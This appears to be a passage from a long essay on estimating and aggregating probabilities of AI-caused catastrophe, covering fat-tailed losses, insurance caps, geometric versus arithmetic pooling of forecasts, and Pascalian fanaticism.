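Weitzman's version has no such threshold, because his power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. Going from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth only doubles the size of the logarithm. With n + k = 10, consumption is therefore about 500 times less likely to fall below a millionth of today's level than below a thousandth. Under a Pareto distribution with index 3, it would be a billion times less likely. Much of the disagreement stems from this choice, which Nordhaus notes is itself an important assumption.

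He also rejected the utility function near zero consumption. Taken literally, it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. And he thought the uncertain parameter in the climate example had an upper limit. He estimated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. Cutting off the distribution there removes the infinity.

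Another complaint was that the theorem doesn't include policies. An asteroid too large to stop might dominate expected loss and still be irrelevant to any decision, like the pencil that might destroy the world.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case that meets the theorem's conditions, but he thought the theorem was a good reason to keep looking.

### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and he returned to the subject in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). There he calls infinity "a side show". Changing the utility function or cutting off the tail makes the result finite, but it can still be very large, and its size depends on where and how the modeler makes the cut. Assuming a maximum temperature doesn't help much either, because nobody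 knows how much damage that temperature would do.

An example from his original paper shows how much the result can depend on the cut. With η = 2, λ = 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, people would pay about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The estimator puts the probability of extinction at 0.67%, so in this model the amount she should want society to spend depends heavily on λ, which nobody can measure.

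The 2011 paper also compares a normal and a Pareto distribution for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman fitted both so that half the probability lies above 3°C and 15% above 4.5°C. They agree where there is some evidence, but the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% under the Pareto distribution and less than one in a million under the normal one. He argues that a policy-maker who gives each a 50% chance of being right should favour the heavy-tailed one. By the two-component formula, the Pareto distribution would supply half of the probability of warming of at least 10°C even with a weight of about one in 20,000.

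Expected harm also depends on the size of the loss, as Weitzman acknowledges. Under a standard damage formula, 10°C of warming costs 19% of output. If the economy first grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damages that mild, even a heavy tail hardly matters. Weitzman finds the formula unconvincing at such temperatures, but he has no measured alternative.

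Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's averaging of the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity. He argued that independent studies of the same quantity should be pooled into one estimate. If one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand, averaging their upper limits gives a figure more than fifteen times too high, because the small study counts as much as the large one. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists would regard the 22 studies as different models rather than repeated measurements, but conceded that the best way to combine them was unclear.

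The estimator must also decide whether to pool or average her reference classes. She can't pool mammoths and asteroids as if they were samples from one population, so averaging makes more sense for her than it did for at least some of the 22 studies. The estimates within the species class are less clearly competing alternatives, since many of them use overlapping extinction records.

### What a cap on deaths changes

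Both economists mention AI only in passing. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible nightmares, and Nordhaus ends with "robotic enslavement". Weitzman does say that whether the theorem matters for a given risk depends on how much people know about that risk. Astronomers have records of asteroid orbits and past collisions, which correspond to a large n. For genetically modified crops, he sees a reason to expect limited harm even before collecting data, because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. That corresponds to a large k. Superhuman AI doesn't exist yet, so n is close to zero, and MIRI and its critics dispute whether anyone has a good argument for a large k.

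But if the estimator measures harm in deaths among living people, it has a real upper limit of about 8 billion. Suppose the minimum loss is one death and every Pareto loss above 8 billion counts as 8 billion. With an index of 1, the mean is then

1 + ln(8,000,000,000) ≈ 24.

The table gives the Pareto mean with and without this cap, and the Pareto component's share of expected harm when it has a 1% weight against the exponential loss.

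| Pareto index | Mean without a cap | Share | Mean with the cap | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3% | 3 | 3% |
| 1.01 | 101 | 51% | 21 | 18% |
| 1 | infinite | all | 24 | 19% |
| 0.5 | infinite | all | 179,000 | 99.9% |

So the cap always makes the expected harm finite, but in some cases a small weight on the Pareto component still dominates it. With an index of 1, the Pareto component supplies half of the harm at a weight of about 4%. With an index of 0.5, it does so at a weight of less than one in 100,000.

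With an index of 1, extinction contributes only 1 of the 24 expected deaths. Each tenfold range of smaller losses contributes about 2.3, so events that kill between one and ten people contribute as much as events that kill between 100 million and a billion. The species class, by contrast, puts a probability of 6.69% directly on extinction, which gives about 535 million expected deaths without a heavy tail.

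Counting future generations raises the cap, and it matters how. Suppose there would be a million future people for every person now alive. If the Pareto tail with index 1 simply continues up to the new cap, its mean rises from 24 to 38. But future people lose their lives only if everyone alive dies, or something comparably final happens. If the tail still ends at 8 billion deaths and the loss at that point jumps a millionfold, the mean is about a million, nearly all of it from a one in 8 billion chance of extinction. If the number of future people has no limit, the cap may disappear altogether and the expectation may be infinite again. (Whether such a small probability should decide anything is a separate question.)

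A form of Weitzman's worry carries over to AI. The estimator can keep expected harm finite by counting only people alive today, but if she also counts future people, her estimate can change by a factor of tens of thousands depending on how she counts them. Each component's share of the total is less sensitive to this choice, because a finite loss of the same size in both components still cancels.

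### Extreme AI losses in insurance

Insurers also have to decide how large a loss could get. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI incidents appear to be getting rarer per unit of use, while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be growing. It warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if developers and users make little effort to control extreme risks. An insurer would then need much more capital for the same expected loss. Insurance normally works because the average loss over many policies is predictable, but with a heavy enough tail, selling more policies would no longer make it predictable. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less, the average never settles, because sooner or later one loss outweighs all the earlier ones.

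Insurers usually solve this with a contractual cap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a bounded maximum loss among its criteria for an insurable risk, along with assessable probability and severity. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers limit what they pay per claim and exclude events such as failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks. These limits make the insurer's expected loss finite but do not reduce the loss itself, which falls on the victims or the government.

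Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, try to estimate the whole loss. They draw on an exercise in the US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. They propose that one team write similarly detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that underwriters estimate the frequency and cost of each. Expected loss is the estimated frequency times the average severity, added up over the different kinds of catastrophe. The procedure is meant to include disasters that have never happened, which an analyst relying on past losses would miss.

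Carpenter and colleagues assume that the mean loss is finite, which rules out a Pareto loss with an index of 1 or less. They also assume that a moment-generating function exists, a formula from which one can calculate the mean, the variance and so on. Weitzman defines a heavy tail as one for which that function is infinite, so taken literally the assumption excludes his case too. Carpenter and colleagues cite other work that handles more extreme losses in similar models. Their own formulas for the precision of the estimates still need a finite variance, which a Pareto loss with an index of 2 or less doesn't have. In the first example, where the index is 1.5, the mean is only 3, but those formulas would not apply.

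## The case for a typical estimate instead of the mean

The estimator's mean of 0.67% is not close to either figure she considers possible. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the right figure is one in 18,600 and a 10% chance that it is about one in 15. Some forecasting researchers think the arithmetic mean is a misleading summary of beliefs like these, and that a better one would be closer to the typical estimate.

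### Six steps to catastrophe

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) argues for using a typical estimate of AI risk instead of the mean. Froolow, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would change its plans.

He adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe happens only if all six steps occur. Then he asked readers of online forums on AI risk and related subjects to estimate the probability of each step, given that AGI exists and the earlier steps have occurred. Catastrophe here means that AI permanently disempowers humanity, which is broader than extinction.

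| Step | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
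| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The averages hide a lot of disagreement, so Froolow ran a simulation. For each step he picked one respondent's answer at random, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no aliens.)

Low answers matter more than high ones in a chain like this. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, whereas changing one to 100% only raises it to 7.8%. About half of the simulated products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Froolow concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. His headline estimate is about 1.6%.

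The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%, about six times as large.

Froolow presents the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of accounting for uncertainty. But the averages in the table are also geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. A commenter pointed out that if the simulation samples each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products must equal the product of the steps' arithmetic means, apart from sampling error. Froolow checked and got 9.74%. So with arithmetic means throughout, uncertainty about each step doesn't lower the overall probability. The rest of the drop, from 9.65% to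 1.6%, comes entirely from the choice of average.

### Whether 1.6% can be the probability

Froolow motivates his approach with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, but nobody should be puzzled to see none.

That is right about aliens, where the mean is a number of civilisations but the question is whether any exist, which has a 50% chance. In the AI simulation, however, the quantity being averaged is already a probability. As another commenter replied, if a coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%.

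Someone who takes the simulated worlds to represent their real beliefs also can't accept the simulation's headline figure of 1.6% as the total probability of catastrophe. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the total.

Froolow answered that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that his main point was about the distribution. I think that point survives, or at least the objection doesn't touch it: a median of about 3% is compatible with a mean of 9.65%. (Whether anyone should act on the mean is a separate question.)

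### Objections to the chain

The simulation combines one respondent's answer to the first step with another's answer to the second, as if each person's answers were unrelated to one another. In a commenter's extreme example, one person says 10% for each of the six steps and another says 99%, so their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%. The average of the two is 47%. If the simulation shuffles their answers, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every simulated chain mixes both people's answers.

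Froolow called this the strongest argument against his method. He found only modest correlations between most of the answers, but when he multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead of shuffling them, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Extreme answers mattered even more. After he dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean was about 7%.

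Other commenters objected that he had varied the model's numbers but not its structure. A model in which everything has to go wrong tends to give low probabilities. If catastrophe requires six independent steps with a 50% chance each, its probability is 1.6%. If humanity instead has to pass six such tests and failing any one is enough for catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 98%. One commenter suggested building several models of both kinds and taking a weighted average of their results, which would be a mixture prior.

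Froolow agreed that uncertainty about structure deserved separate treatment and said the essay covered only uncertainty about the inputs. When he merged some steps, leaving four, the geometric mean hardly changed. But the shorter model still requires every step, so this doesn't answer the objection. He also said he had found only one published model with explicit probabilities, and that people who believe in many routes to catastrophe should publish theirs. That is a fair complaint about the literature, but it isn't a reason to put all the weight on the one he found.

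### The estimator's two classes under geometric pooling

People who combine probabilities from several sources call it pooling. *Linear pooling* takes the weighted arithmetic average, as the mixture mean does. *Geometric pooling of odds* multiplies the odds together after raising each to the power of its weight:

pooled odds = (p_H/(1 − p_H))^w × (p_L/(1 − p_L))^(1 − w).

With 10% weight on the species class and 90% on known threats, geometric pooling gives a probability of 0.0717^0.1 × 0.0000539^0.9, or about 0.011%. Linear pooling gives 0.67%, about 60 times as much. To get 0.67% from geometric pooling, the estimator would have to raise her weight on the species class from 10% to 67%.

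The geometric estimate avoids tail dominance because its formula has no sum that one component could dominate. But it depends heavily on the lowest estimate. If she revised the known-threats figure to one in a billion, her linear mean would hardly change, while her geometric estimate would fall from about one in 9,000 to one in 160 million. Figures that low usually rest on an argument that could be flawed, so the geometric estimate depends most on the number she has least reason to trust.

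An estimate of zero is even worse, because it makes the whole pooled estimate zero. Several of Freitas-Groff's estimates are zero. Froolow had the same problem with his survey and changed every 0% to 1%. That did little harm there, but 1% is about 186 times the known-threats mean.

The choice of method matters here because one component's probability is so close to zero, which is also why tail dominance occurs. If the benign class is instead inventions, at 3.94%, both methods give about 4.2%.

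### The forecasting record

The AI forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends geometric pooling as the default, arguing that linear pooling throws away information. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it one in 1,000. The arithmetic average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider said one in 10,000. The same change would lower the geometric pool from 1.04% to 0.33%, so the insider's knowledge still affects the result.

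His evidence also includes a study by Satopää and colleagues (2014), which compared ways of combining the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A commenter then tested the methods on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean scored 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Dropping those weights worsened the geometric mean's score to 0.130, a bigger difference than the one between the two formulas.

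This is decent evidence for ordinary questions, but it has almost no bearing on the estimator's case. The code for the Metaculus test places every forecast on a grid from 1% to 99%, and the known-threats figure is 186 times smaller than the grid's minimum. An older experiment by David Seaver found that the two methods performed about equally well, but it used probabilities between 5% and 95%.

Sixty-nine questions would also be too few for a fair test. If 69 independent events each had a 0.67% chance, there would be a 63% chance that none of them happened, and a forecaster who had said 0.011% every time would then score slightly better than one who had said 0.67%. A fair test would need many hundreds of questions about very unlikely events, with forecasters who disagreed about them by a factor of a thousand.

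### Consistency under new evidence

Geometric pooling also has a property called external Bayesianity. If everyone agrees how strongly a new piece of evidence bears on a question, a group gets the same answer whether it updates each member's probability and then pools the results, or pools first and updates once. This holds because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and the pooling weights add up to 1.

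Linear pooling with fixed weights fails this test. Suppose the estimator sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, whichever class is right. The species figure rises to 41.8% and the known-threats figure to 0.054%. She gets 4.2% if she averages these with her old weights, but 6.4% if she instead updates her original mean of 0.67%.

But she shouldn't keep her old weights. The warning sign was more likely if the species class is right, so seeing it raises that class's weight from 10% to about 15%. With the new weights, the average is also 6.4%. The inconsistency is a problem for someone who gives two advisers fixed weights. Updating a mixture prior changes its weights as well as its components, so it stays consistent.

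Pettigrew and Weisberg examine a related argument in *Geometric Pooling*. Suppose two people start with the same prior over every possible sequence of coin tosses, and each then sees different tosses. Geometrically pooling their new probabilities for the sequences gives exactly what one person would believe after seeing all the tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg are not very impressed by this, because other formulas give the same result and anyone who knows a colleague's probability for every sequence can usually work out what the colleague saw.

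They prefer a different case, in which the two people share their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin. If one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 in 100, linear pooling gives a distribution with two peaks, one near each frequency. Geometric pooling gives a single peak, as if one person had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. The peak is in the right place, but the distribution reflects only 100 tosses' worth of data instead of 200.

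This counts against pooling the estimator's two probabilities geometrically. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that when both samples are the same size and the shared prior is a Beta distribution, geometrically pooling two people's beliefs about a coin's bias has the same effect as arithmetically averaging their predictions for the next toss. For example, suppose two people start with a uniform prior and each see 98 tosses, one with 9 heads and the other with 49. They give the next toss a 10% and a 50% chance of heads, respectively. Someone with the same prior who had seen all 196 tosses would say 29.8%. The arithmetic average of the two predictions is 30%, while pooling their odds geometrically gives 25%.

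### Arguments for the arithmetic average

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post arguing against geometric pooling of odds as the default, starts from the rule that when exactly one of several outcomes will happen, their probabilities must add up to 1. For example, three experts consider three such outcomes, and each gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each outcome should be one third, but geometric pooling of odds gives 32.5% for each, or 97.5% in total.

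A commenter suggested rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%, as arithmetic averages already do. The reply was that the probability of the first outcome would then rise from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone had also asked about the other two.

Toby Ord, who led the paper on flawed safety arguments, objected to how Sevilla's default, geometric pooling, affects expected values. Suppose someone can choose between a sure 10 and a prize of 500, and two experts put the chance of winning the prize at 10% and 0.1%. The prize is worth about 25 with the arithmetic average and about 5 with the geometric one. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, geometric pooling makes even a prize of 500,000 worth less than the sure 10. Ord found this result crazy, because one of two equally trusted experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

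He doesn't think the arithmetic average is always right, either. If one expert puts an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, its expected lifespan is 10 years according to the first and 1,000 according to the second. Someone who cares about its lifespan should average those to get 505 years, whereas an average annual risk of 5.05% implies only about 20. His approach is to calculate the quantity of interest under each expert's view, then average the results. For a single extinction with a fixed loss, this gives the arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities.

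There is also an accuracy argument for the weighted arithmetic average. In *Aggregating for accuracy*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew measures an estimate by its squared distance from the truth. By this measure, the weighted average always does at least as well as picking one of the estimates at random would do on average, with chances equal to the weights. He proves that no other way of combining the estimates guarantees this for every possible set of true values.

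The proof allows the true values to be any numbers, as they could be for a temperature. But an event either happens or doesn't, so its true value can only be 1 or 0, and the arithmetic average is no longer the only safe choice. In the estimator's case, anything from about 0.65% to 2.1% does at least as well as a random pick whether or not the catastrophe occurs. Her geometric estimate of 0.011% is well below that range, so it does better than a random pick if humanity survives and worse if it doesn't.

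### Exclusive models and considered opinions

As a compromise, Sevilla later proposed using the arithmetic mean of probabilities when combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds when combining experts' all-things-considered views. Ord and the post against log odds also recommend the arithmetic mean when one model is right and nobody knows which.

The exclusive case also requires that how extreme a forecast is gives no clue about which expert knows the most. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same developing situation and stop at different times. The expert who stopped last knows everything the others know, so the best forecast would be to copy that expert, but nobody knows who it is. Averaging the log odds still beat averaging the probabilities, because forecasts tend to become more extreme as information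 comes in, so an extreme forecast is a clue that its author stopped late.

The arithmetic average is therefore right only if the weights already reflect what we can infer about the sources from their numbers. Two examples in the same post's comments show how much this matters. In the first, nine people say that a random lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. Averaging gives about 1%, which is absurd, because we know that the tenth person is confused. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that within a year someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine get one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are identical in the two cases, so any pooling formula would give the same answer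 for both.

Reference classes fit the exclusive case better, since at most one of them can have the right frequency for AI. The known-threats class gives only 0.00539% because asteroids, wars and the like rarely threaten everyone, not because of anyone's considered opinion or inside information about superhuman AI. The insider in Sevilla's example should strongly influence the result because they know more, but that reason doesn't apply to the known-threats class.

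The compromise gives a different answer for people. Researchers who have read one another's arguments and still disagree more closely resemble Sevilla's experts. If one camp of them says 2% and another says 50%, with equal weights, linear pooling gives 26% and geometric pooling gives 12.5%. The results differ by only about a factor of two because neither camp's estimate is near zero.

The boundary isn't sharp because, as another commenter pointed out to Sevilla, assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and an expert's judgment is itself a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively answered that geometric pooling suits people who draw on independent information. Even then, either kind of average can be wrong. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence brings each down to 25%, either average is 25%, but their combined evidence supports 10%. If they start at 10% and each rises to 25%, the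 average is again 25%, but the combined evidence supports 50%.

### Classes that are only partly apt

So far, the estimator's 10% has been the probability she gives to the species class being the right one. She might instead mean that AI is about one-tenth like a new species and nine-tenths like the things people have wrongly feared. She would then have a single model with an intermediate risk.

For that single model, 0.011% is a possible guess. It assumes that each equal increase in resemblance to a species multiplies the odds by the same factor, while the linear figure of 0.67% assumes that each increase adds the same amount of risk. We can't tell from either class which figure is closer to the truth, because there are no records of things that are one-tenth like a species.

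She may well be unsure which of these she believes. Suppose she gives half her weight to the intermediate model at 0.011% and splits the other half as before, with 5% on the species class and 45% on known threats. Her mean is then 0.34%, and the species class still accounts for about 98% of it. She would have to cut her weight on the pure species class to less than 0.2% just to bring the mean down to 0.022%, twice the geometric figure. That requires her to be nearly certain that AI doesn't fully resemble a species, rather than just to think that it probably resembles one only partly.

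If AI belongs fully to both classes, neither kind of pooling is what a forecaster needs. She would need a record of feared inventions that were also more capable than the people who made them, and there are no past cases.

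## The objection from Pascalian fanaticism

The estimator could accept 0.67% as her probability of extinction and still hesitate to act on it, because almost all of it comes from a class she thinks is probably the wrong one. If she bases her decisions on that class because the loss would be enormous, then anyone might be able to control her decisions by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers usually discuss this worry using an imaginary robbery.

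### A mugger without a gun

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead offers to bring Pascal ten times the money tomorrow if he hands over his wallet now. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal replies that he finds the larger promise much less believable, because he doubts the mugger has that much.

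This defence works as long as the probability of payment falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises. To get around it, the mugger claims to have magical powers that make a large payment no harder than a small one. Pascal assigns a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise he made. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal would give up one day for an expected gain of 100. Pascal values every extra happy day equally and maximises the expected total, so he hands over the wallet.

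Every quantity in the story is finite, so Pascal's problem is separate from the infinite expected losses that some heavy-tailed distributions produce. Yudkowsky devised and named the problem. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his version, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. That threat is closer to the case of AI.

*Fanaticism* is the general view that implies Pascal should pay. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the claim that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the smaller good for sure. His main example is a choice between two uses for $2,000. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other would fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter, with a minute chance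 of leading to infinitely many happy lives. His own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers their probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

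Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, recommends the whole series of trades. A *timid* theory at some point permits a person to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

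They construct the same problem for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happy life. Someone who is reckless about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more. They think timidity is even harder to defend here because it usually requires a limit on how bad things can get, and another bad year doesn't seem less bad just because others came before it.

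Wilkinson raises further problems for people who reject fanaticism. Suppose someone would never give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large the prize. If she would accept such a gamble when the sure thing is only sparing a stranger a headache, then her ranking changes when both options are scaled up in proportion, even though the structure of the choice stays the same. If she wouldn't, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two nearly equal probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. If those probabilities were 1% and 1.0001%, for example, a 1% chance of saving everyone on earth would be no better than a 1.0001% chance of curing one headache.

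A popular way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so that additional goods count for less as the total approaches the limit. But if the total includes everyone who has ever lived, then the happier the ancient Egyptians were, the less additional goods count today. The right choice between two charities could then depend on what archaeologists discover about the Egyptians' lives, which neither charity can affect.

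These problems are serious, but fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. They also argue that if someone is unsure which theory of value is right and handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, then any credence at all in a reckless theory forces her to be reckless herself. This resembles tail dominance, except that the components are theories of value, and the reckless theory dominates because so much is at stake if it is right.

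Some philosophers refuse to choose between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, sceptics about fanaticism should prefer a middle position, permissivism, on which preferences can be incomplete and so neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's trades in a blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks decision theory is a tool that people managed without for most of history and can set aside when it leads to paradox, and that it breaks when values are huge. A person who takes that advice still needs to know whether eight billion deaths is huge in this sense, or whether only far larger values are, such as 10^50,000 years of life.

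### The humble cosmologist

Someone who is very uncertain can end up in a similar position without meeting a mugger. In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, the post that describes Harriet's three models, titotal also gives the example of a journalist who asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist says he doesn't know. When the journalist insists on numbers, he gives a 1% chance to each of the hundred tenfold ranges between 10^−100 and 1. His median is 10^−50, but the journalist uses the mean of the distribution and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

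The arithmetic is correct. The top range runs from 10% to 100%, and if he spreads his belief evenly over orders of magnitude, the average probability within it is about 39%. With a weight of 1%, that range contributes 0.39%. The range below contributes a tenth as much, the next a hundredth, and so on, for a total of 0.43%. About 90% of that total comes from the top range, so this is an example of tail dominance with a hundred components.

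The cosmologist is outraged because he meant to express complete ignorance but ended up claiming that a simulation shutdown is more likely to kill him than a plane crash.

titotal then gives him a decision to make. An inventor has built a planet-sized device that would hypnotise any simulators into protecting us forever, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that using it will destroy the universe. The cosmologist has five minutes to decide, and nobody will be able to build another one. Using the device would lower his mean probability of doom from 1 in 230 to 1 in 1,000. titotal would not press the button under any circumstances.

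titotal objects in the post that averaging inflates the estimated risk from threats that are hard to disprove. Astronomers can count asteroids, and humanity would not have had time to evolve if large impacts were frequent, so titotal puts the risk from an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million this century. Nobody has any evidence of simulators, but averaging puts the risk from them more than 4,000 times as high because nobody can rule out the top range. titotal suspects that the same method would make ghosts and psychic mind control look more dangerous than asteroids.

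### Accepting 1 in 230

Several commenters took the journalist's side. One pointed out that the median the cosmologist prefers depends on how he describes his beliefs. If he decides that the simulators, if they exist, have already made their decision, then every scenario has a probability of doom of either 0 or 1, with 0.43% of his belief on the scenarios where it is 1. His mean stays the same, but his median drops from 10^−50 to 0.

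A second commenter thought the headline was misleading even if the average was right, and would have preferred it to say that an expert sees a 1% chance that we live in a high-risk world. Readers might then want someone to check that estimate rather than build defences against simulators.

Suppose the example involved an asteroid instead of the simulators. Astronomers calculate a 1 in 230 chance that it will kill everyone, and a mission to deflect it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone by accident. Launching the mission seems reasonable. If the cosmologist would launch it but won't press the button, he probably doesn't believe his own 1 in 230, as one of the commenters suspected. He could consistently refuse to press the button if his real weight on the top range were below about 0.14%, a seventh of the weight he gave the journalist.

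### Blaming the prior

Where did the 1% come from? The cosmologist chose 10^−100 as the lowest probability worth considering, divided everything above it into a hundred ranges, and treated them all alike. A commenter worked out that for a lower bound a, the mean of such a distribution is approximately

−1/ln(a).

| Lower bound | Median | Weight on the top range | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^−10 | 10^−5 | 10% | 1 in 23 |
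| 10^−100 | 10^−50 | 1% | 1 in 230 |
| 10^−1,000 | 10^−500 | 0.1% | 1 in 2,300 |

The top range supplies 90% of the mean in every row, but its weight depends entirely on where he set the lower bound. As that bound approaches zero, so does his mean. The 1% therefore reflects his choice of bound rather than a judgment about simulators.

The cosmologist has no neutral prior to use instead. The Jeffreys prior, which Freitas-Groff used for inventions, would give him a 50% chance of shutdown before any evidence. The commenter who suggested it thinks he would be right to reject that too, because most things that could be true are not, and people don't give the same benefit of the doubt to the idea that the universe sits on a giant turtle's back. Unlike the turtle, simulators have an argument in their favor, but the cosmologist doesn't know how to turn an argument into a probability. Another commenter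 treated 1 in 230 as an annual risk and observed that the universe should then have ended long ago. The problem with this reasoning is that observers always find their own universe intact, although the commenter also thought it strange that nobody has noticed any partial shutdowns.

This reply seems right about the cosmologist, and it partly answers the complaint about claims that are hard to disprove. Averaging inflates such a claim only if someone automatically turns "I can't rule it out" into a weight like 1%. Doing that for every claim would soon produce an implausibly high total risk. For example, 230 independent threats at 1 in 230 each would imply a 63% chance that at least one of them kills everyone.

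The estimator chose her weights differently. She put 10% on the species class based on her judgment about whether AI resembles a new species, and that weight wouldn't change even if she lowered her figure for known threats to zero. Her judgment might still be poor, but the 10% isn't probability left over after she counted the known threats.

### A 1% credence and an airstrike

titotal's other decision is about AI. Most of the world has signed a treaty against giant AI computing clusters, and the United States is building one anyway, to cure cancer. The treaty nations have threatened to bomb Silicon Valley, and the United States has threatened nuclear war in return. Charlie has to decide whether to launch the strike. He is 99% sure that the danger from AI is nonsense, and gives 1% to the argument that this cluster would kill everyone. According to titotal, he should strike if he follows expected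 value and thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction, and he would be crazy to do it.

The expected death tolls are closer than that. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. But Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. If a war over the cluster would be as bad, Charlie should not strike if the chance of starting one is more than about 1.5%. The chance is probably higher than that, given the explicit nuclear threat. Expected value favours the strike more clearly if he counts only extinction, or if he also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

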